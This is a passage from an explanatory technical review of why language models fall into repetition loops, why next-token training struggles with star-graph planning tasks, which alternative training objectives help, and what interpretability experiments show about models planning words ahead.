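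Changing the training loss can also weaken a model's ability to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes models whose training loss excluded tokens that an induction head could predict. Their accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and 89% lower in a stricter version.

These experiments make the data and circuit explanations of loops look more compatible. Text with repeated pairs makes copying useful for prediction, so training builds heads that copy, and these heads then respond to repetition in the model's own output. Li and colleagues' repetition dropout would have interrupted this process during training by hiding the earlier words that copying needs, while switching off heads interrupts it after training.

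It is still unclear how much of repetitive training data's effect on looping comes from these induction heads. To find out, researchers could train one model on highly repetitive text and another on less repetitive text, then weaken the first model's induction heads until they copy no better than the second's. If the effect comes only from those heads, the two models should loop equally often. Any remaining difference would have to come from elsewhere in the network, perhaps from the more diffuse support for loops that Mahaut and Franzon found after natural text.

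## Why do reasoning models repeat the same steps?

Copying circuits help explain why a loop continues, but not why one begins midway through a sensible argument. Such loops are a particular problem for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Pipis and colleagues note that loops had become less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models.

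### How often open models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Each model wrote 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. The table shows the share of responses in which the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

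| Model | Looping responses, greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

A looser definition that counts any run of 10 tokens occurring 10 times would raise QwQ-32B's rate to 49%, but nearly all the extra responses that the researchers inspected were harmless, such as ones that kept reusing a formula.

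Loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", which could only happen on problems they had solved.

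Pipis and colleagues found that loops make up a larger share of all responses as problems get harder. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) looked only at futile attempts, and found that the share ending in repetition fell from 13% to 2% as problems got harder. Most of the other futile attempts were plausible derivations with subtle errors. Both findings can be true if harder problems cause many more failures of every kind, because loops can then become more common overall while making up a smaller share of the failures.

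*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes loops that begin before a model has reached an answer from loops that begin afterwards. Compressing the parameters of Qwen3 models to two-bit precision made both kinds more common. Compression leaves the training data and objective unchanged, so damage to the network alone can increase looping.

### What the gap between student and teacher shows

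The two OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, which means that they are students trained on text their teacher wrote. If a student gave every token the same probability as its teacher, greedy decoding would produce the same text from both, and they would loop equally often. The smaller student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%, so the student must have learned the teacher's probabilities imperfectly. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast between distilled open models, whose most severe formatting problem was looping, and DeepSeek-R1, whose unreadable answers all came from valid but excessively long deductions.

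Pipis and colleagues also compared student and teacher from the same starting point. They took the student's response to the problem about pairing twelve letters and cut it off just before the final loop. The student looped in all five greedy continuations, and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for key insights. One of the student's continuations contained an insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

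But a teacher cannot always escape a loop. On another problem, the researchers cut off the student's response after it had begun repeating a line of arithmetic and had QwQ-32B continue it. QwQ-32B got stuck in the same loop in all five continuations. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mismatch Matters* that a teacher continued its student's loop in 93% of cases under greedy decoding. The teacher's low rate of looping therefore depends heavily on not entering loops.

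Repetition can undermine on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. This method reduces exposure bias because the student trains on its own text. But in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the share of repetitive responses rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. Repeating a phrase 16 times reduced the measured difference between student and teacher by a factor of 63. A student can therefore match its teacher on almost every token of a useless response, which leaves little for training to correct.

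### When the right step is hard to recognise

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning could cause loops. In one, the model cannot tell which step would make progress. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text moves forward with probability 0.7 and goes back over old ground with probability 0.3. The backward step is easy to learn, but the learner cannot tell the correct forward step from four others, each of which is correct equally often. If $p$ is the probability of going back and $n$ is the number of forward steps that look alike, the average loss is

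$$-p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

where $q_0$ is the probability that the learner gives to going back and $q_i$ is the one it gives to forward step $i$. The loss is lowest at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. Going back keeps its probability of 0.3, while each forward step gets 0.7/5, or 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, although the training text usually went forward. With these probabilities, three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause the problem, since each would get only 0.23.

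If the model returns to the same point with the same probabilities, at a temperature of 0 it will go back every time. It would still go back about 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, about 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1.

To test this, the researchers adapted the star graph, a planning task in which several separate paths leave one centre and a model must find the path that ends at a given goal. They added a starting point before the centre and trained a small transformer on walks that moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumped back to the start. With five paths of four steps each, the model often bounced between the start and the centre under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. With paths of two steps, the correct choice was easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

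In another version, the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At the centre, they took the correct path with probability 0.5, one of the four wrong paths with total probability 0.2, and went back with probability 0.3. This gave the model a way to recover from a wrong choice. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal in about 72% of cases, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. A model that cannot tell the five paths apart picks the correct one on only 14% of its visits to the centre, so it needs about seven visits on average, compared with two for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature makes the model leave the loop but doesn't teach it which path is correct. OpenThinker3's responses likewise remained longer than its teacher's at high temperatures, even though most of the loops had disappeared.

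### When the same small error returns

A model can also loop when none of the choices is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues trained another transformer on walks that took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and returned to the centre if it didn't lead to the goal. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same path each time it returned to the centre. Under greedy decoding, it visited the path it favoured almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At every higher temperature they tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time.

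The model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the centre. Copying the previous choice cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of visits, even though greedy decoding never selects the second choice.

These loops come partly from errors in learning and partly from using greedy decoding on a task that calls for random choices. Even a perfect learner would leave greedy decoding with a five-way tie, and a decoder that always broke the tie in the same way would loop. Because the model's errors were small, raising the temperature almost eliminated the loops. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks were about 30 tokens long, as in the training data.

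Changing the training data also stopped the repetition. When the probability of retaking each already tried path in the training walks was 0.1 lower than before, the model never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

The two mechanisms can combine. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Once the model has tried one of these wrong paths, it can recognize that path from its own earlier text but may still be unable to tell the other nine apart. It should then give the failed path 0.125 and each of the others about 0.097, so greedy decoding repeats the mistake. On average, the trained model visited the path it took most often about 17 times. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained their small models after Taehyun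 Kim pointed out a padding error.

Real models also return to steps that have already failed. OpenThinker3 1.5B made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, restarted, and made the same mistake about five more times. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems repeatedly resumed from a step the model had already rejected, and that larger models did so less. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), 11% of 2,847 failed chains of thought from 12 models returned to states they had already explored. But either mechanism could produce this behaviour, and it is hard to list a model's possible next steps in real text and measure the probability of each.

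### Loops in meaning

Reasoning models can also loop without repeating themselves word for word. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) describes a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that used nearly all of its 16,384-token budget on 9.2% of problems under greedy decoding and 3.2% under sampling. In these cases, it kept rechecking its work in new words. Only 5 of the 46 greedy cases contained much verbatim repetition near the end, and all 46 had wrong answers.

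Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Three of its seven tasks are long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and the other four are puzzles or paradoxes that require careful tracking of earlier steps. The table shows the share of responses that looped. The closed models were run in their thinking modes.

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
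|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The models were told not to skip any steps, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. On AIME 2025, none of the models that Duan and colleagues tested looped in more than 10% of cases.

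They found no significant relation between looping and model size, which appears to conflict with Pipis and colleagues' results. But in both Qwen families, loops of statements became less common as models grew. In Qwen3, loops of digits became more common at the same time, so looping overall hardly changed. Distillation doesn't always cause heavy looping. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, looped less than Qwen3-8B.

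Simple classifiers used the network's internal activity to distinguish loops of statements from normal reasoning with more than 99% accuracy. This accuracy is less impressive because repeated text gives the network nearly the same input each time. Signs that appear before the wording repeats are more informative. Duan and colleagues found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent just before a loop, as the model made repeated attempts at correction, and that these words received more attention. This fits the idea that a model defaults to an easy step when it has no way forward, but the researchers did not alter the attention to test whether it caused the loops.

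A monitor that tracks internal signs of an approaching loop detected 64–76% of loops of statements before the wording repeated, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. However, it gave false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses. If only one response in 100 looped, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

### Training models out of loops

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes a method that trains a model only on the token where a loop begins, which is the first token of the first repetition. The method takes up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions and makes them more probable than the original token, while keeping the scores of other tokens close to their old values. Training stops once about 35% of the alternatives outrank the original token, because longer training often created new loops.

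Further training reduced the looping rate from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Both models also scored better on benchmarks, although the training taught them no new mathematics or programming. Before the training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better at higher temperatures. Afterwards, both models did best with nearly greedy decoding. For these models, randomness seems to have helped mainly by breaking loops.

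*Jais 3* (2026) applied the method to six Arabic-centred models and measured looping after each stage of post-training, at temperatures of 0.1 to 0.6.

| Parameters | After fine-tuning on examples | After training against loops | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
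| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Fine-tuning had raised the average rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. About half of the text the models learned to write at this stage was chains of thought, which often restate facts and backtrack. Pipis and colleagues suggest that such text gives models easy backward steps to learn, though fine-tuning also changed much else.

Reinforcement learning has had mixed effects on looping. It made little difference in Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version of Phi-4-reasoning given a small amount of it. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, looping fell from 15% after fine-tuning to 4.3% after preference training and 0.4% after reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found looping in 48.1% of a model's AIME 2025 responses when training rewarded whole answers,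 and 26.5% when it rewarded individual steps. But the paper counts any response with more than 20 self-correcting phrases as looping, and 42.5% of the looping responses from the model rewarded for individual steps were correct, which means many of them were not stuck.

Loops still occur in recent open models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models. The smallest one looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, it got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the other 41. Reasoning sometimes made looping more frequent. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with its thinking mode on, and in none with it off.

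Lazaridis and colleagues then altered a few components in each of the four models, as few as one neuron in the smallest. On new prompts and random seeds, the number of responses that looped fell from 46 of 384 to 12. But when they allowed longer responses, the two larger models sometimes spent thousands of tokens rechecking and rephrasing facts that they could not recall.

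## Does next-token training keep models from learning to plan?

Pipis and colleagues adapted their star graphs from a planning test in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the test to separate two failures that critics often confuse. A model may have learned accurate next-token probabilities but still go wrong while generating because small errors add up, as in LeCun's formula. A program that checked each step and backtracked could then recover the plan. But teacher forcing may also fail to produce an accurate predictor, leaving such a program no plan to recover.

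### One hard step and three easy ones

In the version with five paths, each path has four nodes beyond the centre. The prompt lists the 20 edges in random order, each as a pair of node numbers with the node nearer the centre first, and then gives the centre and the goal. Suppose the centre is 7, the goal is 58 and the correct path is 7, 12, 40, 3, 58.

Under teacher forcing, the model already has 12 in its input when it predicts 40. Only one edge in the list starts at 12, so the model can look up the next node without using the goal. It can find 3 and then 58 the same way. A component much like an induction head can do this lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

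The shortcut doesn't work for 12, because five edges start at 7. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a left-to-right model has to find the goal in the edge list and trace its path back to the centre before it can write this token. Here that means going from 58 to 3, then to 40, then to 12.

A model that guesses the first node and copies the rest has a loss of about 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) on the first node and almost none on the other three. It gets 80% of the nodes right when given the correct earlier nodes, but finds the right path 20% of the time when it generates the path itself.

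The loss on the first node is still high, but training doesn't go on to reduce it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model could have learned the backward search in stages from the later nodes, since 3 is one lookup from the goal, 40 is two and 12 is three. Once the shortcut predicts 40 and 3, they contribute almost nothing to the loss, and the model has to learn the whole search from the first node alone. It gets no partial credit there, because one wrong lookup in the chain of three leads to a wrong node. If each lookup could be any of ten operations, there would be 1,000 chains to try. They concede that there are far fewer chains to try if the model tends to repeat one operation, which is all that this task requires.

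### What the controls found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them perfectly, if it could, then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives accuracy on graphs with five paths.

| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
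|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Earlier nodes hidden | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| First node only | not tested | 18.9% | not tested |

Mamba has no attention, so attention cannot be the reason for the failure. The models had also learned the shortcut. When given a random first node, they followed that path to its end more than 99% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Errors during generation were not the main problem, because a small transformer given the correct first node rarely went wrong afterwards, even on paths of 40 nodes.

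Writing the path backwards made the task easy for all three models, but it also removed the need to plan, since each node then follows from the one just written. "Teacherless" training is a better test because it replaces each earlier node in the path with the same uninformative token, so the model has to work out the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large learned to do this, and its accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal. The two models trained from scratch could not fit even the training data.

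The last row rules out the explanation that the shortcut diverted the model from a solution it would otherwise have found. In that case, training on the first node alone should have helped, and it did not. The model seems to need the later nodes as intermediate training targets, in a form that the shortcut can't predict.

### Changing the task and keeping the objective

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, agrees that the shortcut absorbs the useful training signal but denies that next-token prediction has to fail. Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers on up to 100 million freshly generated graphs. The ordinary task remained unlearnable, even with only nine nodes, so a shortage of examples was not the cause. Several modest changes to the training then made it learnable on small graphs:

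- randomly hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes
- training on certain branching trees and testing on star graphs
- naming a random node on the path as the goal
- mixing paths of different lengths

All four changes keep teacher forcing and next-token prediction. With mixed path lengths, the shortcut still works on every path, so a model can learn the task even when the shortcut is available. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they break the search into smaller problems. A goal two steps from the centre requires one backward lookup, a goal three steps away requires two, and the model can learn longer searches from shorter ones. On this view, the original task is hard partly because it is so uniform.

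The order of the edges also matters. The task became learnable when each path's edges were listed in order, even with edges from other paths in between. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so when the edges are shuffled, the model needs one method for an edge listed before its neighbour and another for an edge listed after it.

In another experiment, the models had to write out which end node each first node led to before giving the path. They learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could identify the first nodes and the end nodes and sort one of the two sets, but they could not match a first node to the end of its path, although that only requires following edges. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a path, not planning. But to choose 12 because of 58, a model has to reconstruct the path internally before it writes anything, which fits the usual definition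 of latent planning. The result suggests a narrower weakness in planning, which is difficulty chaining several lookups before writing a token.

Frydenlund had proved in an earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), that transformers of this kind can represent the solution with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the path's length. But they learn it much less reliably. All the remedies stopped working as the graphs grew, and under conditions closer to the original experiment, naming a random node as the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. The results therefore refute the claim that next-token training can't teach this kind of planning, but leave open whether it teaches such planning poorly.

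Work on more general graphs supports both halves of that conclusion. Frydenlund describes experiments by Saparov and colleagues (2025) in which ordinary left-to-right transformers learned to search graphs of varied shapes. Their success depended heavily on which shapes they were trained on, and they did worse on larger graphs, even when they wrote out a systematic search.

### Predicting several tokens at once

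Multi-token prediction changes the objective instead. In the design that Gloeckle and colleagues introduced in 2024, several output layers, or heads, share one network, and head $m$ predicts the token $m$ places ahead:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \log P_{\theta,m}(x_{t+m} \mid x_{\le t})$$

With $k = 1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction. The model can still generate one token at a time using the first head, so the extra heads affect only what it learns.

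Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared next-token and multi-token training of transformers on star graphs with two paths of five nodes, including the centre. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 training graphs.

Multi-token training might help only because the shortcut can't directly supply the extra prediction. To test this, Huang and colleagues built a task on binary trees, where the path branches at every step and the shortcut never works. On this task, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings.

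Their proof concerns the smallest star graph, with two paths of three nodes. One of their examples has the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The prompt ends with the goal, 0, and then the start, 3, so the model receives the sequence 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3 and has to write 6. A two-layer transformer can do this in two steps:

1. In the first layer, every position looks back one place. The final 3 picks up the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge 6→0 picks up the 6 before it.
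2. In the second layer, the last position uses the goal it has picked up to find the earlier 0, and retrieves the 6 stored there.

Huang and colleagues show that the network can implement this solution under either objective, but the two objectives push the first layer in different directions. When training starts, the second layer averages all positions equally. The answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list but never in the second-to-last position, which always holds the goal. The next-token loss therefore reduces the first layer's attention to that position. The second head has to predict the token after 6, which is the goal, and its loss acts on the first layer directly. This prediction is trivial, since the goal is already in the prompt, but it trains the first layer to look back one place, which the harder prediction of 6 requires. The second layer can then learn to match the goal.

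The proof relies on a heavily simplified transformer that starts with its attention weights at zero and learns one layer at a time. The proof may explain the benefit of multi-token prediction better than it explains the failure of ordinary models. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected next-token training to learn three-node paths easily, and the correct choice was indeed easier for Pipis and colleagues' transformer on paths of that length. With five nodes, a second prediction head at the centre can't reach the goal either. It has to predict the second node on the path, which takes one fewer backward lookup than predicting the first, so it probably helps by providing the kind of smaller problem that Frydenlund describes. Huang and colleagues did find similar backward-tracing attention in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on five-path graphs.

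### Objective, format or optimiser?

The next-token objective rewards planning on this task, because a model that always chose the right first node would have a lower loss than one that guessed. The network can also represent the solution. Training fails because the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, does not reach that solution.

But whether the optimiser fails depends on the other factors. Multi-token prediction solves small graphs in the original format, and Frydenlund's changes to the training examples solve them with the original objective. Using a larger pretrained model can also help, without changing the format or the objective. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained Llama models on 200,000 star graphs with ordinary next-token prediction. On graphs with five paths, the 1-billion-parameter model scored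 20%, which is chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 100%. The larger model still guessed when there were 20 paths, or two paths of ten nodes, so size and pretraining raised the limit but did not remove it.

Whether a model learns to plan also depends partly on luck. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) trained masked diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in any order. With five paths, some runs reached near-perfect accuracy while others stagnated. Only the orders that worked backwards from the goal gave a robust training signal, and whether a run found them was down to chance.

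Poor planning on star graphs therefore does not come from next-token prediction alone. Next-token prediction with teacher forcing makes the solution hard to find when every training example has the same shape, but a different objective, more varied examples or a better starting point can each be enough for the model to find it.

### Predicting internal states and inserting goals

A weakness of multi-token prediction with separate heads is that each head predicts its token without knowing what the others predict. In *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) instead have the model predict later tokens from its current internal state and the tokens in between, which are fed in through a small extra module. Their method solved five-path graphs, while separate heads solved only the smallest graph they tried, which had two paths of five nodes. Their method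 also added fewer parameters, raising the total from 10.7 million to 11.3 million, compared with 13.1 million for separate heads.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train the model to predict its own next internal state. During training, a small network predicts $h_{t+1}$ from the current state $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$. This pushes the model to make each state a compact summary of everything in the text so far that is relevant to what comes next. With 200,000 training graphs, the method solved close to 100% of star graphs in all three sizes tested, up to seven paths of seven nodes, which neither of the multi-token methods did. Ahn and colleagues had used an easier setup, with half as many node labels and new graphs in every batch.

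Teoh and colleagues also tested the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The overhead figures below come from a separate run with language models of about 1.3 billion parameters.

| Training objective | Steps ahead | Countdown accuracy | Parameters in training | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | none | 33.1% | 1.32 billion | 3.09 |
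| Extra tokens, separate heads | 1 | 39.2% | 1.37 billion | 2.80 |
| Extra tokens, joint | 1 | 39.0% | 1.34 billion | 3.15 |
| Next internal state | 1 | 54.8% | 1.40 billion | 3.09 |
| Extra tokens, separate heads | 8 | 57.3% | 1.72 billion | 1.70 |
| Extra tokens, joint | 8 | 55.0% | 1.34 billion | 2.02 |
| Next internal state | 8 | 58.7% | 1.40 billion | 1.73 |

Predicting one state ahead achieved most of the gain with almost no loss of speed. At eight steps, the three methods scored similarly, and all slowed training by at least a third. Models wrote most of the false equations at the end of a solution, when they could no longer reach the target. Poor planning led to false statements here, as it did with the wrong verbs in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment.

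The size of these gains depends a lot on the setup. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, next-token training reached 60.3% accuracy on Countdown, and predicting seven tokens at once raised this only to 64.9%. The same change raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

Thankaraj and colleagues edit the training text and leave the network and the loss almost unchanged. In half of the examples, they insert a later part of the path before the first choice, between two special markers. The example path might become 7, [40, 3], 12, 40, 3, 58. The model then has to predict 40 and 3 before it receives 12, so it can't reach them by copying one node after another from the centre. With five paths, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama rose from 20% to 100%, even when it generated the path normally, without writing a goal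 first. On two paths of ten nodes, normal generation stayed near 50%, but one version of the method reached 91% when the model wrote its own intermediate goal. The method makes the text longer in training and whenever the model writes a goal.

Developers can also add multi-token prediction to a pretrained model. Extra heads work less well here because they add many parameters that must be trained from scratch. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025) instead insert special tokens into the training text and train the model to predict, at each one, a token some distance ahead. Ordinary tokens can't attend to these special tokens, so the finished model runs without them. The insertions make training sequences longer, but the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems even when both used the same amount of computation.

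Star graphs are a poor way to choose between these methods, as Frydenlund argues, because small details of the setup can determine whether a model learns the task at all.

### From star graphs to chatbots

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the same failure could affect fiction. Someone writing a story about a double agent has to decide on the secret before writing the apparent betrayal, but a model in training can predict the later explanation from the events already on the page. They did not test this, and said it was unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

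The effect may well be weaker in ordinary text. The node numbers in a star graph are arbitrary, and every example has the same shape. Ordinary text contains arguments, recipes and stories of many lengths, so it probably includes the kind of easier problems that made star graphs learnable. Its early words also often give clues to what comes later, while the first node in a star graph gives none until the model has traced the path.

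Changing the training objective has so far brought only small gains on ordinary language. After training on 100 billion tokens of web text, Teoh and colleagues' next-token model averaged 58.8% on eight standard benchmarks. The multi-token models scored between 58.6% and 58.8%, and the best model that predicted internal states scored 59.2%. The next-token model was still the best at predicting the next token. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests, so they may be a poor measure of how well a model plans a long text.

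Story writing is closer to the original conjecture. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on short children's stories and had GPT-4 judge the results. When they specified a future event, GPT-4 preferred their model's stories to those of an ordinary model prompted with examples 77% of the time. Without a specified event, it preferred them only 40% of the time. The training made the model better at reaching a goal someone else had chosen, but there is no sign that it got better at planning its own stories.

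Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because it usually lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning for this reason in its tests of latent planning. A reasoning model could solve a star graph by writing the path backwards, or by guessing a path and checking where it ends. With five paths, ten independent guesses would include the right one about 89% of the time. But when Frydenlund let models list the path's nodes in any order before answering, they did not learn to list them backwards.

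If the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, a reward for the correct path would depend almost entirely on the first node. Reinforcement learning might not help much then, because the task would be close to the control in which GPT-2 Large trained on the first node alone and scored 18.9%. A reasoning model's success on a planning task is therefore weak evidence that it can plan before it writes. Evidence of that has to come from inside the network, and it exists for some models trained on ordinary text, such as the larger Qwen-3 models.

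## Do language models plan ahead internally?

Researchers can sometimes use a probe to read a later word from a model's internal activity before the model writes it. This does not by itself show that the model planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many later tokens from a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, although the model only has to add two each time. A probe could also predict the next hundred tokens from a model in a repetition loop, since they are already in the text. And a probe may find information that the network hardly uses, as it did with the animals in the children's story experiment.

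Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two causal conditions. A model's internal representation must cause a later word to be produced, which they call forward planning, and mustshape the words leading up to it, which they call backward planning. Experimenters can test for both by altering the representation and checking whether the later word changes and whether the words before it change to fit.

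### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model can reliably continue this one with "an" only if it already represents a word like "accountant". All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" rose with model size and passed 80% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

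Inside the larger model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Where "a" was correct, neither zeroing nor multiplying the features for the upcoming word had much effect, probably because "a" is the default and requires no planning.

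The middle-sized models seem to have the planning mechanism but to use it inconsistently. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an".

The planning features for "accountant" promote "an" mostly through intermediate steps, not simply by association between two words that often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the features while holding all others fixed, so that the boost could reach the output only directly, and the effect was much weaker. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1" in "there is 1 dog", where they found similar planning features.

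The mechanism is not general. On a Spanish version of the task, in which the model chose between "el" and "la", few planning features were active and altering them did little. Results were better in Chinese, which requires a particular measure word before many nouns, much as English counts cattle by the "head". Replacing one planned noun with another produced the matching measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% at best, though the test had only ten sentences.

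### A rhyme chosen at the line break

"An" comes only one token before "accountant", but Lindsey and colleagues found planning over a longer distance in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to pick a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

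These features also influenced the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features from the line break helped to produce the simile by promoting features for comparisons at "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the simile and wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model was likely to end the line with "green". The same change had no effect when they made it at tokens other than the line break.

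In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with a word the researchers had injected ("rabbit" or "green") 70% of the time. It usually wrote the rest of the line to fit that word. With "green" injected, for example, it followed a first line about the silver moon's gentle light with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it is less clear how often Haiku plans when researchers don't intervene. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The injection results show that the model can write towards a target it has been given, but they are weaker evidence that it usually sets one itself.

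### Rhyming in open models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but suppressing the features for "habit" changed the output only when the model was about to write that word, so it appears to have improvised.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was active as soon as the model had written "sorted". Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket early, and the program failed its test. On other programming tasks, and even at other tokens of the same program, the model improvised.

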